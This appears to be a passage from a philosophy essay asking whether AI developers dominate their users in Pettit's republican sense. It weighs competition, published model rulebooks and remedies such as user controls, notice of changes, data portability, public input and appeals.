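If 6 per cent would leave, the developer has a financial reason to refuse the advertiser. All users then keep the honest advice, including those who would never have bothered to switch. This is a real answer to the third premise, because something outside the developer's good will makes it consider users' interests. In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor argues that competition restrains market power and "in the limit, even eradicates" it. In that limit, every customer would leave at the slightest worsening, so slanting the advice could never be profitable.

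By the same calculation, if only 3 per cent of subscribers care enough to leave, the slant is still profitable after all of them have gone. Competition therefore protects people with widely shared objections better than those with unusual values. And if the developer hides the slant, hardly anyone will leave because of it. Taylor himself says that people need information and money to be able to leave, so his argument gives republicans no reason to rely on an unregulated market.

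Some republicans doubt that a choice of masters is enough to make someone free. The nineteenth-century labour republicans, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, pointed out that a worker with no land or tools could leave any particular boss but had to work for someone. Likewise, a translator may be able to leave any particular AI company but not to earn a living without using one. If the companies compete for her, none can make her terms much worse at will. But competition won't help her much if she objects to a value they all share, and the evidence on switching suggests that they share many.

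### Whether publishing the rules is enough

Developers can also reply that their power isn't arbitrary, because they publish the rules their models are supposed to follow. The *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) explains that Pettit objects only to arbitrary interference. When the rules are public, users can see what to expect and critics can point out when a model breaks them. Notice of a change also gives people time to object or leave.

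Pettit thinks that powerful people can't reduce their domination of others by controlling themselves, unless their scruples make them unable to interfere, as a deep neurosis would. Something external has to remove the option of interfering or make its consequences too severe to consider. OpenAI wrote its own rulebook and has revised it repeatedly, so on this view the rulebook doesn't reduce any domination OpenAI has over users.

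That seems too strict. Once a company has published a rule, journalists can report when the company breaks it, customers can cancel, and a court may decide that the company misled them. These external checks would be much weaker if nobody knew what the company had promised. But they mostly punish the company for breaking its rules, and do much less to stop it from adopting worse ones.

### Whether the power to interfere is too common to be a wrong

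The most basic objection is that the mere capacity to interfere with others is everywhere. A gentle giant could beat up almost anyone he meets, a gifted talker could persuade gullible people to give up their savings, and a supermarket could stop selling meat tomorrow. If they all dominate the people around them, domination is too common to be a serious complaint. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

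One solution is to apply the words "with impunity" strictly. The giant would probably go to prison if he beat somebody up, so he can't do it with impunity, whereas a developer normally faces no penalty for changing a model's values. This is better than counting only actual or attempted interference, which would imply that the kindly master doesn't dominate his slave and that a violent husband doesn't dominate a wife who avoids his anger by flattering him.

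A supermarket can stop selling meat without penalty, just as an AI company can change its model's default values. The supermarket's customers will see at once that the meat has gone and can shop elsewhere, but a woman whose assistant has become slightly more hostile to her sister may not know that she has a reason to switch. A critic can therefore accept that the power to make such changes is too common to be wrong in itself, and still object to it when users depend on the company and the changes are concealed.

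The philosopher Niko Kolodny takes the objection further in *The Pecking Order* (2023), arguing that what people rightly resent is being made inferior to someone else, and that another person's mere capacity to interfere with them need not make them inferior. Steingrüber and Baum borrow his term "tempering factors" for background conditions that affect how objectionable a restriction is, such as whether people can easily go elsewhere.

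On this view, most users have little to complain about. Buying a subscription doesn't make a customer inferior to Anthropic's staff, any more than buying groceries makes her inferior to the grocer. Users would have a stronger complaint if a developer's staff and favoured clients had a model that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had to accept the staff's judgement of what was good for them.

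The two views may lead to similar conclusions in practice. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) discusses a critic who wants republicans to replace non-domination with non-subordination, but who agrees that people who escape subordination gain a kind of freedom, "having no other individual as master". On both views, even a kind slave owner does wrong, and a claimant who can't avoid a model would be a more serious case than someone who uses it to plan dinners.

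### Which remedy answers which complaint

Users who say that a developer "coerces" them may have quite different grievances, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

| Remedy | Complaint it answers | Working example | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User controls | The model's values aren't mine | OpenAI's model gives both sides of a tax debate by default, but will argue one side on request | Whether to keep offering the control |
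| Notice before changes | The model changed without warning | OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT 15 days ahead | Whether to make the change |
| Portable data | Leaving would cost me too much | Users can save old conversations and give them to a rival | The model's values |
| Public input | Nobody asked us | OpenAI has revised its rulebook in response to public feedback | Which suggestions to accept |
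| Appeal | The company treated my case wrongly | Meta's Oversight Board, for social media posts | Usually, the rules themselves |

User controls are most useful to people who simply want a model with different values. They also change whose wishes the model follows. If a gambler tells his assistant never to discuss betting after midnight, and it later refuses, he is like an alcoholic who is glad that the liquor cupboard is locked. But a control won't help a user who hasn't noticed the leaning in the model that she would want to change.

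Notice and portable data both make exit a stronger check on the provider. In the invented advertiser example, notice raises the number of subscribers who know about the slant, and portable data raises the number who could practically leave over it. If the two together raised departures from 3 to 6 per cent, the slant would no longer be profitable. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation partly supports portability by giving people a right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have supplied, though this may not include what an assistant has inferred about them.

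Public input is the only remedy on the list that directly addresses public authorship, and it is hard to do well. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested one method in five studies with 2,508 people. Some participants chose a principle for an AI without knowing their own position, so they could not tell whether the choice would benefit them. They chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than participants who knew their position did, and were more likely to stand by that choice on reflection. The reason was greater concern for fairness, not their politics or attitude to risk. This suggests that people can choose principles for AI without just favouring themselves, but these were experiments whose results bound no developer.

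Developers sometimes describe training a model on human ratings or written principles as a form of public input. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, by Schuster and Kilov, argues, according to MINT's summary, that neither method gives a model political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this objection mistakes the purpose of the methods. Training on raters' judgements puts values into a model but doesn't settle whose values they should be. Similarly, the principles used in Constitutional AI could come from a public vote or from three executives.

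Appeals suit decisions about particular people, such as closing the account of a security researcher who asked how to break into her own server. Abiri recommends an impartial review with published deadlines and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the outcome. Nobody could hear an appeal against every refused request for a recipe, so for small matters he suggests clear general principles instead of individual explanations.

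Most of these remedies depend on the developer's continuing goodwill, so by Pettit's standard they do little about domination unless somebody else can enforce them. A law could require companies to announce changes, give users their data and hear appeals in serious cases, without dictating what their models should say about abortion or taxes. Such a law would give users more power over developers while giving governments little new power over the models' values. Public input is harder to enforce safely, because a government that runs the consultation may also decide whose answers count.
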